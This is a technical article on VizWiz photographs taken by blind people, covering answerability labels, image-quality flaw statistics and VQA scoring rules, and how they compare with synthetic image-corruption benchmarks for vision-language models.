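# Answerability and Image-Quality Labels in VizWiz as a Model for Corrupted Visual Question Answering

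## Background: VizWiz photographs and synthetic image corruption

VizWiz is a public collection of photographs that blind people took with their phones, most paired with a question the photographer spoke aloud. Sighted workers later answered the questions or said they could not, and a second round of workers marked what was wrong with the pictures. Many of the photographs are blurred, badly lit, or aimed slightly to one side of what the question is about.

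Researchers who study how computer vision copes with poor images often make them by taking good photographs and using a program to add measured amounts of blur, noise or artificial fog. Each such change is a synthetic corruption, and a benchmark that applies a fixed set of them to an existing test set is a corruption suite. Nobody has to write new answers, because the test set already has correct ones. But those answers usually come from people who saw a cleaner picture, whereas the VizWiz workers saw each photograph as it was taken.

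### Visual question answering and its score

Visual question answering (VQA) is the task of answering a question about an image. For example, a system might be given a photograph of a table and asked "How many slices of pizza are there?" The answer is a short text, in this case a number. *VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) proposed the open-ended version of the task, in which questions and answers can be worded freely. It also introduced a dataset of 204,721 photographs from COCO, a large collection of busy scenes, with three questions per photograph and ten people's answers to each question. Most systems tested on VQA today are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

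Ten answers are there because people word things differently, and because they sometimes plainly disagree. One person's "white" is another's "tan" or "off-white". The score counts how many of the ten people gave exactly the answer the model gave:

$$\text{accuracy} = \min\left(\frac{n}{3},\ 1\right)$$

with *n* the number of matching human answers. Three matches earn full marks. Before the comparison the official scoring code, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* sets it out, puts everything in lower case, turns number words into digits and strips articles and most punctuation, so that "Eight." and "8" count as the same answer.

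Suppose seven people answer the pizza question with "8", two with "6" and one with "7". A model that answers "8" scores min(7/3, 1) = 1. A model that answers "6" scores 2/3, and even "7" earns 1/3. Published scores differ a little from these, since the official code averages the formula over all ten ways of leaving one person out. (This keeps machine scores in line with human ones: to score a person, one can compare the answer only with the other nine.) For the answer "6", two of the ten groups of nine contain one match and eight contain two, which gives (2 × 1/3 + 8 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.6. The other counts work out in the same way:

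| People out of ten who gave the model's answer | Formula as written | Averaged over groups of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 4 or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The formula is still in use. *StaR-KVQA* (2025) applies it to questions that need knowledge from outside the image, and the public VizWiz challenge page, *Answer Visual Questions from People Who Are Blind*, specifies both the formula and the averaging.

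The accuracy score measures agreement with people who saw the image, but someone who hasn't seen it can still earn a good part of that score. Agrawal and colleagues also had people answer from the question alone. They were right 40.81 percent of the time, against 83.30 percent for people who saw the image. Their guesses were right 67.60 percent of the time on yes/no questions and 21.22 percent on questions whose answer was neither yes/no nor a number. A correct answer about a damaged image is therefore weak evidence that the answer is still visible in it.

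### The VizWiz application

The VizWiz photographs come from a phone application of the same name. *VizWiz* (Bigham, Jayant and colleagues, 2010) describes the prototype, which ran on the iPhone 3GS with VoiceOver, the phone's built-in screen reader. The application guided the user through taking a photograph and recording a spoken question, then sent both to a server. The server showed them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. A worker looked at the photograph, could play the recording, and wrote an answer, which the phone read aloud. To shorten the wait, the server began recruiting workers as soon as the user started taking the picture, and gave them earlier questions to answer until the new one arrived.

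Eleven blind iPhone users tried the VizWiz prototype for a week and asked 82 questions, among them "What denomination is this bill?" and "Can you please tell me what this can is?" The first answer took 133 seconds on average. The photograph was good enough to answer 55 of the 82 questions. Most of the other photographs were too blurry (17) or too dark (9). Bigham and colleagues counted "This image is too blurry" as a correct reply when it was true. By that rule, the first reply was correct for 71 of the 82 questions. The same reply would count as wrong in a corruption suite that keeps the clean image's answer.

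A second version of VizWiz added automatic warnings about dark and blurred pictures, with the caveat that no such detector works every time. For example, a picture may be dark because the user photographed a black sheet to ask its color.

### From the application to a dataset

The application came out in May 2011. Over four years, 11,045 people used it to ask 72,205 questions. They could send their questions to paid workers, to Facebook, Twitter or email contacts, or to IQ Engines, an image-recognition service. Gurari, Li and colleagues (2018), in *VizWiz Grand Challenge*, turned these questions into a public dataset. They started with the 48,169 questions whose askers had agreed to anonymous sharing, had workers transcribe the recordings to remove the askers' voices, and re-saved every image to strip its metadata.

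Gurari and colleagues then describe removing 14,796 questions. Crowd workers flagged 4,626 because the picture showed part of a face, a name, an address or something else that could identify the photographer. Two in-house experts took out 2,693 more, and 7,477 were removed because the question had fewer than two words. These removals should leave 33,373 questions, but the released set has 31,173, and Gurari and colleagues do not account for the other 2,200 in that description.

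Some of these removals affected image quality. The experts discarded 578 questions because they suspected that someone could process the blurred or overexposed photographs to recover private details. By itself, this step made the released photographs slightly better than the ones users sent. Other removals may have had the opposite effect, since photographs with a legible address had to be clear enough to read.

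Gurari and colleagues collected ten new answers to every question from Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, based on the 2015 protocol, and left the replies that users had originally received out of the dataset. They told the workers that the pictures came from blind people. They also added two replies to the instructions, "unsuitable image" for when the picture was too poor to use for answering the question and "unanswerable" for when the question could not be answered from the image. For 28.63 percent of the questions, at least half of the workers gave one of these two replies.

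Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020), in *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, later had workers judge the pictures without regard to the questions. Their set of 39,181 images is larger than the question set because it includes photographs that users sent for a caption (17 percent) as well as those sent with a question (83 percent). Five workers looked at each image, described it or marked it unrecognizable, and ticked its flaws on a list. The question set has also grown a little since its 2018 release. The *Dataset Card for "VizWiz-VQA"* from lmms-eval, a software suite for testing multimodal models, lists 4,319 validation questions, up from 3,173, and the same 8,000 test questions.

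### Why these photographs differ from web images

Most image datasets, including COCO, draw on the web. Gurari and colleagues point out that somebody has already judged these pictures good enough to upload. A person who takes five photographs of a birthday cake and posts only the best one leaves out the four that would interest a study of poor images. Chiu and colleagues note that dataset makers often filter again, removing pictures that still look too poor. A blind photographer cannot make the first check, and may learn that a picture is blurred only when a worker replies, about two minutes later, that they cannot make it out.

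The questions in the older datasets were also selected. Agrawal and colleagues showed workers a photograph and told them to stump a "smart robot" with a question that any human could easily answer while looking at the scene, so the answer was normally visible in the photograph. In VizWiz, the person asking did not know what the camera had captured. The unanswered questions include "When is the expiration date?" and a request to read an oven's temperature setting.

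A blurred VizWiz photograph, however, has no intact original, so researchers cannot compare the two to see what the blur removed. Synthetic corruption starts with clean images, which remain available for comparison, and a program can apply the same damage at the same strength to thousands of them.

### The ImageNet-C recipe

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) established the usual form of corruption suites. It introduced ImageNet-C, which applies fifteen kinds of corruption in four families to the clean images in ImageNet's validation set. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, each with one of a thousand labels, such as "toucan".

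| Family | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each kind of corruption comes in five severities, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted versions. Most kinds imitate something that happens to real cameras, such as quick movement (motion blur) or bit errors (impulse noise). Where they could, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruption within each severity, so that no two images get the same cloud of fog. Developers may train networks on clean ImageNet but should not train them on the corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how a network handles unfamiliar corruptions.

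Let *x* be a clean image, *y* its label, *f* the classifier and *c* a corruption that changes *x* but not *y*. Corruption robustness is the probability that *f*(*c*(*x*)) = *y*, averaged over the corruptions.

Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich report a model's errors relative to those of AlexNet, an older network, rather than raw error rates. For each corruption, they add up the model's errors over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet. For ResNet-50, a stronger network, these ratios average 76.7 percent over the fifteen corruptions. They give fog as an example of a hard corruption because it often obscures an object's class more than a change in brightness does. Dividing by AlexNet's errors puts fog and brightness on a comparable scale, but it doesn't distinguish pictures in which fog hides the object from everyone from those in which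 a person could still see it.

ImageNet-C also leaves out much of what goes wrong in phone photographs. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) pointed out that ImageNet-C has no occlusions, translations or rotations, so three of the six flaws on the VizWiz workers' list (obstruction, bad framing and rotation) have no real counterpart in it.

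Newer test suites fill part of that gap using the same method. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applies 49 image changes, including rotation and masks that cover part of the picture. Of these, 42 come in three severities and 7 in a single form, which makes 133 settings. The researchers ran eleven vision-language models on samples from two multiple-choice tests, changing the images but keeping the questions and correct options. On MMBench, the more visual of the two tests, a mild frosted-glass blur lowered the accuracy of the nine models in the main comparison by about 8 points on average, while a drastic loss of brightness lowered it by 1.6. The researchers also tested every model with no image at all. Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 90.2 percent on the clean pictures, still scored about 42 percent (derived from the published difference of 48.2 points), so guessing raises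 scores here much as it did for the people tested in 2015.

*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)* (2024) also scores open-ended questions separately for each corruption and severity level, using the human-answer formula. Its notation indexes accuracy by corruption and level, but indexes the set of human answers only by question, because the people who gave those answers saw the clean photograph.

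In the pizza example, ten people look at a clear photograph, and most of them count eight slices. A program then blurs the photograph, and the model either answers "5" or replies that it cannot tell. Both responses score zero, whether the cuts between the slices are still faintly visible or have vanished. A drop in accuracy on corrupted images therefore does not show whether the answer was still visible.

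## What it means for a visual question to be unanswerable

Answerability is a property of an image and a question together, because whether a photograph is good enough depends on what someone wants to learn from it. A blurred picture of a shirt may still show that the shirt is green, even if nobody could read the washing instructions. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, define answerability as whether the image provides sufficient evidence to answer the question.

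A VizWiz question is labeled unanswerable if at least half of the ten workers who saw it replied that they could not answer it. This label can differ from He and Chen's definition because people sometimes guess without good evidence and sometimes give up on a picture that someone else could read.

### The two replies

Gurari and colleagues gave workers examples of when to use each of the two added replies. Workers were to choose "unsuitable image" when a picture was too poor to answer the question, such as one that was all white, all black or too blurry. They were to choose "unanswerable" for any question they could not answer from the image, such as one unrelated to it. Among the published cases, "What type of soup is this?" received "unsuitable image" and "Who is this mail for?" received "unanswerable".

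The two replies overlap. A worker who can't read a blurred soup label also can't answer the question from the image, so either reply fits, but each worker could give only one. A count of "unsuitable image" replies may therefore miss some workers who gave up because of the blur. *HalluPrism* (2026), a study of errors in vision-language models, avoids the overlap by telling models to reply "unanswerable" in both cases, but that reply doesn't show whether image quality was the problem.

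Gurari and colleagues also encouraged workers to give their best guess when they didn't know an answer, such as the breed of a dog, and to try even if the question made no sense. After each answer, workers chose "no", "maybe" or "yes" to show whether they thought they had answered correctly.

For ordinary answers, these choices give a rough idea of who was guessing. They are harder to interpret when the reply is "unanswerable". A "yes" could mean the worker is sure the picture contains no answer, while a "no" could mean the worker failed to find one. A sample record on the VizWiz challenge page has "unanswerable" replies marked both ways.

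### How the rate depends on the counting rule

The 2018 paper contains three similar-looking rates:

- 28.63 percent of questions are unanswerable, because at least half of the workers gave one of the two replies.
- 34.6 percent of questions have the answer type "unanswerable". (The other types are "yes/no", "number" and "other".)
- 28 percent of images drew "unsuitable image" from at least two workers.

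The agreement threshold is the number of workers who must choose a label before it counts. It is five out of ten for the 28.63 percent figure and two out of ten for the 28 percent figure. The answer type has no fixed threshold. VizWiz's challenge page describes two ways of assigning it. The older method takes the type of the most popular answer, while the newer one gives each of the ten answers a type and takes the most popular type.

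Suppose a blind person photographs a can and asks "What kind of soup is this?" The picture is blurred, and the ten replies (invented for this example) are:

- "unsuitable image" (three workers)
- "unanswerable" (one)
- "tomato" (two)
- "soup" (two)
- "tomato soup" (one)
- "chicken noodle" (one)

If "unsuitable image" belongs to the "unanswerable" type, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Count | Result |
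|---|---|---|
| At least half gave either reply | 4 of 10 | Answerable |
| Type of the most popular answer | "unsuitable image", 3 | Unanswerable |
| Most popular type | 6 ordinary answers, 4 others | Other |
| At least two wrote "unsuitable image" | 3 | Counts toward the 28 percent |

If one of the people who wrote "tomato" had written "unsuitable image" instead, five of the ten would not have answered the question, and it would be unanswerable under the half rule. The newer answer-type rule would produce a tie.

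The example also suggests why 34.6 percent is higher than 28.63 percent. People who give up write one of two fixed phrases, while people who answer choose their own words. "Tomato" and "tomato soup" count as different answers, so the votes for tomato are split. This probably happened often in the real data, since only two or three people gave the most popular answer for about 25 percent of the questions (the sum of the published 9.67 and 15.5 percent).

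The 28 and 28.63 percent figures are close by coincidence. A photograph counts toward the 28 percent if two workers wrote "unsuitable image", even if the other eight answered the question without trouble. A question that all ten workers called "unanswerable" doesn't count toward it.

The rate also differs between the training and validation sets. *Vision And Text Transformer For Predicting Answerability On Visual Question Answering* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) counts 5,542 of 20,523 training questions (27 percent) and 1,382 of 4,319 validation questions (32 percent) as unanswerable in the 2020 release. This difference is nearly as large as the one between 28.63 and 34.6 percent, so a quoted rate should come with both the counting rule and the part of the dataset.

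None of these thresholds affects the accuracy score. In the soup example, a model that replied "unsuitable image" would match three people's answers and get full marks, although the question is answerable by the half rule. A model that answered "tomato" would score 2/3.

### Thirteen reasons for having no answer

Poor image quality is only one reason why people cannot answer a question from a photograph. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) lists thirteen reasons and illustrates most of them with an ordinary photograph of a picnic. For image quality, the important distinction is whether a better photograph of the same view would have shown the answer. It would not if the answer depends on something outside the frame or not visible from that side.

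Davis doesn't sort his categories this way, but his descriptions mostly settle whether a clearer photograph would help:

| Reason | Example | Would a clearer photograph of the same view help? |
|---|---|---|
| Detail too hard to make out | The color of a man's eyes | Often |
| Something is in the way | Whether a lidded pitcher contains lemonade | No |
| Outside the frame | What is casting a shadow on the blanket | No |
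| Unclear spatial relation | Whether a tree is more than 20 feet from a pole | Rarely |
| Visible only to a viewer with the right knowledge | The decade of the photograph | Rarely |
| Visible in some photographs but not this one | Who is the youngest person | Rarely |
| Hardly ever visible in any photograph | Whether a woman has perfect pitch | No |
| False premise | The color of a horse that isn't there | No |
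| Low-quality image | The type of soup in a poor VizWiz photograph | Often |
| Irrelevant question | The capital of Alaska | No |
| Not a question | "Hello, this is another try." | No |
| Nonsense | What the rug ate for lunch | No |
| Gibberish | The color of things with a made-up name | No |

If the image is poor, Davis recommends saying that there is a problem with the picture. If the question has a false premise, he recommends denying the premise ("There's no horse in the picture"). For a hidden or illegible detail, he distinguishes between "I don't think it's possible to tell" and "I can't judge", because the second leaves open that someone else could. VizWiz workers had only the label "unanswerable" for nearly all of these cases. Even a worker who knew the capital of Alaska should have used that label for a question asking for it, since the photograph doesn't show the answer.

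Some VizWiz questions are unanswerable for reasons unrelated to image quality. Le and colleagues reproduce "What will I do tomorrow" as an unanswerable example. The first validation item in *VizWiz VQA*, a copy of the dataset on the hosting site Hugging Face, is "Ok. There is another picture I hope it is a better one." Eight of the ten workers replied "unanswerable", one wrote "blank screen", and one wrote "cannot repair this computer automatically", apparently an error message on the photographed screen. If so, at least one person could read the picture, and the item is unanswerable because it doesn't contain a question.

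The reason a question is unanswerable affects what the person holding the phone can do about it. Davis points out that identifying what information is missing, and why, is the first step toward getting it. A robot might move its camera, push an obstacle aside or wait. A blind photographer who hears that a label is blurred can hold the phone steadier, but this won't help if the label is facing away from the camera. *VB* (2026), a benchmark that builds on Davis's point, tests whether models can tell if a question is unanswerable and identify why.

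### Difficult, ambiguous, subjective and malformed questions

People also disagree about questions that do have an answer. In *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?*, Bhattacharya, Li and Gurari (2019) showed workers a question with its ten answers and asked them to mark every reason the answers differed. Low image quality and an answer missing from a good image were separate options, and the definitions of the other options help distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

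A difficult question needs expertise, special skill or a lot of effort. Bhattacharya and colleagues give two examples, deciding whether a rash comes from a bug bite and counting the sheep in a crowded field. A patient person could count the sheep because they are all in the picture. The rash is a less clear case, because a doctor might recognize it from the photograph when ten crowd workers can't. The VizWiz label only reflects what its workers could answer, and they were all told to guess if they didn't know.

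An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable interpretation even though the image is good. "What is this?" is ambiguous if the photograph shows a shopping cart in a store, because "store" and "shopping cart" are both correct. A subjective question asks for an opinion, such as whether an outfit looks good. In both cases people may give different answers even though they can all see what the image shows. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (2022), a study of ambiguous questions, also distinguishes ambiguity from visual uncertainty. One of its examples of uncertainty is "Where is the white wine bottle?", to which people answered "not visible" and "empty".

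A malformed question may or may not be answerable. Many VizWiz recordings started late or stopped too early, but Gurari and colleagues note that one can often still work out the intended question. "Oven set to thanks?" presumably means "What is the oven set to?", and a worker who can see the dial can answer it. The remark about hoping for a better picture, however, has no intended question to recover. The workers didn't separate malformed questions from missing answers very well. Bhattacharya and colleagues found that when workers marked a VizWiz question as invalid, they usually also marked the answer as not present.

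### Four borderline cases

Under the 2018 instructions, a worker should write "unsuitable image" only if the picture is too poor for them to answer the question. If someone asks the color of a blurred shirt and the worker can see that it is green, the question is answerable and the correct reply is "green". By contrast, a sharp photograph taken under a yellow lamp may leave the shirt's washing instructions readable but its color in doubt.

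When the expiration date is on the far side of a milk carton, the photo is missing content. A question about the date is unanswerable however sharp the photo is, and the photographer has to turn the carton around. If the photo is also blurred, the crowd worker can't tell whether the date is on the visible side and may well write "unsuitable image". That label describes the photo fairly but wrongly implies that a sharper one would have shown the date. Only synthetically corrupted photos have a clean original to check. If the date is missing from the original too, the blur didn't remove it.

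Guesses are harder to classify. Suppose the writing on a soup can is illegible but the can is red, and seven workers write "tomato". The question is then answerable by the half rule, but it may not be by He and Chen's definition, since a red can could contain many other things. Comparing the guess with the true answer wouldn't show whether the question was answerable, because the guess could be right by chance. In the second validation item of *VizWiz VQA*, the question is what a medicine is. Several workers wrote "night time" and at least two wrote "unanswerable". The answers alone don't show whether anyone read those words on the package or inferred them from its design.

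An answer can also be correct but too coarse. "Soup" is a reasonable answer to "What is this?" but useless for "What type of soup is this?" The half rule counts it as an answer in both cases. Bhattacharya and colleagues call such differences granularity, as with "plane" and "Boeing". Blur usually removes fine detail first, so as it gets stronger, people may go from "tomato soup" to "soup" to "can" without ever writing "unsuitable image". The question would then count as answerable throughout, even though the person who wanted to know the flavor lost the answer once people wrote only "soup". Exact-match scoring has the opposite problem, because it gives "soup" no credit if all ten people wrote "tomato soup".

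### Predicting answerability in 2018

Gurari and colleagues also tested whether a program could predict which VizWiz questions were unanswerable. They trained small neural networks on 20,000 questions and tested them on 8,000 others. One network received only the question, another only the image, and a third both.

They scored the networks by average precision. The network ranks the test questions from most to least likely to be unanswerable, and one then goes down the list and notes at each point what share of the questions so far really are unanswerable (the precision) and what share of all unanswerable questions have turned up (the recall):

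$$\text{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

with *P* the precision and *R* the recall at step *n*. A perfect ranking scores 100 when expressed as a percentage. A random one scores about 29, the share of unanswerable questions (derived from the 28.63 percent for the whole dataset).

| Input | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 49.0 |
| Image alone | 64.0 |
| Question and image | 71.7 |

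Gurari and colleagues attribute the strong result for images to poor photographs, which often make questions unanswerable. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate image quality. The label combines "unsuitable image" with "unanswerable", and a network given only the image could also learn which kinds of objects people tend to ask unanswerable questions about. A network trained to predict only the "unsuitable image" replies would have been a better test.

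Predicting answerability from the question alone also works much better than chance, so some questions are more likely than others to have an answer regardless of the photograph. Adding the question to the image raises the score by 7.7 points (derived), which is consistent with answerability depending on both.

Gurari and colleagues also tried an existing program for detecting irrelevant questions. Its developers had trained it on good photographs paired with questions that didn't fit them, such as a question about a horse when the picture had none. On VizWiz it scored 30.6, about as well as a random ranking. Trained from scratch on VizWiz, the same method reached 60.5, so the original training was apparently poor preparation for problems like blurred labels and fingers over the lens.

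Later networks did a little better. In 2020 Chiu and colleagues reached 74.0 with a network that also predicted whether the image was recognizable. Le and colleagues report 76.96 for a newer type of network, which they compared with the best entry in the 2020 VizWiz contest and an adapted version of their earlier model. The three studies used different splits or releases of the data, so the improvements are approximate.

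He and Chen use similar single-input tests to look for flaws in benchmarks. If a program can tell from the image alone that a question is unanswerable, the image may contain an accidental clue. TUBench, for example, includes questions about tables that were made unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a program that saw only the images identified them with over 99 percent accuracy. A benchmark that treated every heavily blurred image as unanswerable would have the same flaw, since a model could score well just by detecting blur.

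Blur did prevent people from answering some VizWiz questions, but a model trained on the dataset could still learn to refuse whenever a photograph looks bad, even if the question is only about the color of a shirt. Without special training, today's models tend instead to answer when they should refuse. He and Chen put questions about natural photographs directly to eight open vision-language models, which on average declined to answer only 11.4 percent of the unanswerable ones.

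## Unrecognizable photographs and the six quality flaws

VizWiz-QualityIssues, the dataset that Chiu and colleagues built from VizWiz photographs, has one label for photographs whose content people could not make out and six others for what was wrong with the picture. A thumb over the lens may hide everything, but a soup can may still be easy to recognize in a blurred photograph.

### The labeling task

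Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each photograph, apparently without seeing a question about it, since none appears in the published description of the task. They could zoom in, move around the picture and rotate it. They first had to describe the photograph in one sentence or click a button that filled in "Quality issues are too severe to recognize the visual content." Next they ticked every flaw they saw on a list of six. There was also a box for other flaws, with space to explain, and a box for no flaws. Workers had to tick at least one box to finish.

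*Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) describes the captioning dataset made from the workers' sentences. The instructions asked for at least eight words about whatever might matter to a blind person, and told workers not to describe the quality problems. Clicking the button was less work than writing a caption, which could have tempted some workers to click it too often. Gurari and colleagues therefore reviewed workers who had clicked it for more than half of their pictures, as well as those who had been the only one of five to click it, or the only one not to. They blocked reviewed workers who had done poor work from taking part in later batches.

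The agreement threshold for every label is two of the five workers. A photograph therefore counts as unrecognizable if two people clicked the button, even if the other three described what they saw. The captioning study lists how many photographs received each number of clicks, and adding up those shares shows how much the rate depends on the threshold:

| Workers who had to click the button | Unrecognizable photographs (derived) |
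|---|---|
| At least 1 | 31.5% |
| At least 2 | 14.8% |
| At least 3 | 8.9% |
| At least 4 | 5.3% |
| All 5 | 2.2% |

Chiu and colleagues report the 14.8 percent rate in the second row. Exactly two workers clicked the button for 5.9 percent of all photographs, or 40 percent of the unrecognizable ones (derived). For each of these photographs, most of the workers thought they could tell what it showed.

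Chiu and colleagues calculate that asking for captions of unrecognizable photographs wasted $3,829 and 379 hours of work, at 13.2 cents and 47 seconds per judgment. The calculation includes all five workers for each photograph, but in about 38 percent of these judgments (derived), the worker wrote a description instead of clicking to mark the photograph as unrecognizable. Some of these descriptions may have been wrong, but the money spent on the others wasn't wasted.

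### How common each flaw is

| Flaw | What the label means | Share of photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | Part of a necessary item is missing from the picture | 55.6% |
| Blur | The picture is blurry | 41.0% |
| Rotation | The picture needs turning before one can view it properly | 17.5% |
| Too dark | The picture is underexposed | 5.6% |
| Too bright | The picture is overexposed | 5.3% |
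| Obstruction | A finger over the lens, or another unintended object, hides the scene | 3.6% |

The label for other flaws applies to 0.8 percent of the photographs, and the label for no flaws applies to 48.4 percent. The shares for no flaws and bad framing (55.6 percent) add up to 104 percent, so at least 4 percent of the photographs, or about 1,570, have both labels (derived).

A photograph can be labeled both badly framed and free of flaws because each label needs only two votes from the five workers. Suppose a photograph shows a cereal box with its top edge cut off. Three workers tick bad framing because part of the box is missing. The other two see at once that it is a cereal box and tick "no flaws". Both labels have enough votes, so the photograph gets both. If each label needed three votes, a photograph could get both only if at least one worker had ticked both boxes.

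For the same reason, the dataset doesn't support Chiu and colleagues' statement that roughly half of the photographs have quality flaws. They subtract the 48.4 percent with no flaws from 100 to get 51.6 percent, but bad framing alone affects 55.6 percent. The 51.6 percent is the share of photographs that fewer than two workers considered free of flaws.

### How often a flawed photograph is unrecognizable

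A blur label means that at least two workers saw blur, which could be anything from slightly soft edges to a smear of color. Workers did not rate severity, so the harm a flaw does has to be estimated by comparing the flaw labels with the label for unrecognizable photographs.

Chiu and colleagues write that just over 40 percent of obstructed, dark and bright photographs are unrecognizable. Their chart shows 47.5 percent for obstruction, 47.3 percent for darkness and 40.5 percent for brightness, compared with 8.3 percent for rotation.

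The figures for blur and framing follow from numbers in their text. Among unrecognizable photographs, 71.0 percent are blurred and 71.2 percent are badly framed. Bayes' rule turns these shares around, from how many unrecognizable photographs are blurred to how many blurred photographs are unrecognizable:

$$P(\text{unrecognizable} \mid \text{blur}) = \frac{P(\text{blur} \mid \text{unrecognizable}) \times P(\text{unrecognizable})}{P(\text{blur})} = \frac{0.710 \times 0.148}{0.410} \approx 0.26$$

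$$P(\text{unrecognizable} \mid \text{framing}) = \frac{0.712 \times 0.148}{0.556} \approx 0.19$$

About 10.5 percent of all photographs are both blurred and unrecognizable, which is the numerator of the first fraction. Since 41 percent of all photographs are blurred, about a quarter of the blurred ones are unrecognizable. This matches the chart, which shows 25.5 percent for blur and 18.9 percent for framing.

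One can also work out how often photographs without a given flaw are unrecognizable, by removing the flawed ones from both totals:

| Flaw | Unrecognizable, with the flaw | Unrecognizable, without it (derived) | Share of unrecognizable photographs that have the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | 47.5% | 14% | 11.6% |
| Too dark | 47.3% | 13% | 18.1% |
| Too bright | 40.5% | 13% | 14.6% |
| Blur | 25.5% | 7% | 71.0% |
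| Bad framing | 18.9% | 10% | 71.2% |
| Rotation | 8.3% | 16% | 9.9% |

An obstructed photograph is nearly twice as likely to be unrecognizable as a blurred one. But blur is so much more common that about six times as many unrecognizable photographs are blurred as are obstructed (derived). Chiu and colleagues therefore suggest that camera software for blind people should concentrate on detecting camera shake and finding the object in the frame.

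The table doesn't show how many photographs each flaw made unrecognizable by itself. The shares for blur and framing in the last column add up to 142.2 percent, so at least 42 percent of the unrecognizable photographs have both flaws (derived). If a photograph shows half a milk carton in heavy blur, the labels don't show whether reducing the blur, improving the framing or only doing both would have made it recognizable.

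The order of the task may also have affected the flaw labels. A worker who had just clicked the button to mark a photograph unrecognizable still had to tick a box in the list of flaws. If the photograph was a gray smear, bad framing was a reasonable choice because no object was visible, even if the photographer had aimed the camera correctly.

Rotation is the only one of the six flaws whose photographs are unrecognizable less often than photographs without it. Chiu and colleagues attribute this to people being able to tilt their heads or turn the picture on the screen. That explains why rotation does little harm, but not why rotated photographs are recognizable more often, since turning a picture makes it no clearer than one taken upright. A likely reason is that people can only tell that a picture is rotated if they recognize something in it, so nobody would label a completely black photograph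 as rotated, even if it was taken upside down.

Even among photographs labeled as having no flaws, 3.9 percent are unrecognizable, or about 1.9 percent of the whole dataset (derived). Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that judging image quality is partly subjective. Under the threshold, a photograph can again receive both labels, for instance if two workers clicked the button and two others described the picture and saw nothing wrong with it.

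Bad framing raises the chance of an unrecognizable photograph less than most of the other flaws do, probably because people can identify many things from a part. For example, workers can recognize a milk carton from half of it, but the expiration date may be on the missing half. Workers who don't know that someone asked for the date have no reason to mark the photograph as unrecognizable.

### Which flaws occur together

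To find out which flaws tend to appear in the same photographs, one might simply count the photographs that have both. But bad framing would then seem closely related to everything, since more than half of the photographs have it. Chiu and colleagues correct for this with an interrelation index. For two flaws *A* and *B*, it is

$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)}{P(B)} - \frac{P(B \mid \text{not } A)}{P(B)}$$

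The index is the difference between how common *B* is among photographs with *A* and how common it is among photographs without *A*, divided by how common *B* is overall. It is zero if the flaws are unrelated, positive if they tend to occur together, and negative if they tend not to.

Here *A* is "too dark" and *B* is "too bright." Both labels apply to 0.53 percent of the photographs and 5.6 percent are too dark, so 0.53 / 5.6 = 9.5 percent of the dark photographs are also too bright. Among the rest, (5.3 − 0.53) / 94.4 = 5.1 percent are too bright. Dividing each share by 5.3 percent, the share of all photographs that are too bright, and subtracting the second result from the first gives about 0.83 (derived).

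The published value is 0.74, or 0.73 with the two flaws swapped. Rounding explains only part of the gap, because even the most favorable unrounded inputs cannot bring the result below 0.78 (derived). The index is clearly positive in any case. This surprised Chiu and colleagues at first, since darkness and brightness seem mutually exclusive, but they then found photographs with both. The phone's flash may go off in a dark room without a blind photographer knowing, which produces a bright spot in dark surroundings.

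They go further and say that the index measures causality from *A* to *B*, so that a positive value means the presence of *A* triggers *B*. The formula can't show this. Rearranged, it is

$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)}{P(A)\,P(B)\,(1 - P(A))}$$

Swapping *A* and *B* changes only the last factor in the denominator, from 1 − *P*(*A*) to 1 − *P*(*B*). Any difference between *I*(*A*,*B*) and *I*(*B*,*A*) therefore comes from how common each flaw is, and is not evidence of which one causes the other. Chiu and colleagues prove that both values always have the same sign, so if their result were read causally, it would mean that darkness and brightness cause each other. Their flash explanation, in which a dim room leads to both flaws, is more plausible.

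The index is still useful as a measure of association. Of the fifteen pairs among the six flaws, ten have positive values, four have negative values, and one pair, blur and rotation, is unrelated. Brightness and obstruction have the strongest positive association, at about 1.5. Three of the four negative pairs combine rotation with darkness, brightness or obstruction, as one would expect if people notice rotation only in pictures they can make out.

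The index also gives a better estimate of how many photographs are labeled both badly framed and free of flaws. Solving the rearranged formula for *P*(*A* and *B*), with the published value of −0.71, gives about 17 percent (derived), far more than the minimum of 4 percent. The dark and bright example showed a discrepancy, so this figure is approximate. If it is roughly right, more than two thirds of the photographs have at least one flaw, counting both this 17 percent and the 51.6 percent not labeled free of flaws, nearly all of which should have one.

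### Automatic quality scores

Many programs measure image quality, and they could remove the need for five people to look at each photograph. Some compare a damaged image with its original, but VizWiz has no undamaged originals. Others, called no-reference programs, compute a single quality score from the image alone. Chiu and colleagues ran five of these on the whole dataset. BRISQUE and NIQE use statistical measurements that their developers chose by hand, while CNN-NRIQA, DNN-NRIQA and NIMA are neural networks.

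The quality scores of unrecognizable and recognizable photographs overlapped heavily for all five programs. Chiu and colleagues conclude that none of the programs can tell the two groups apart. They base this on plots of the scores and don't report how many errors the best possible cutoff would produce.

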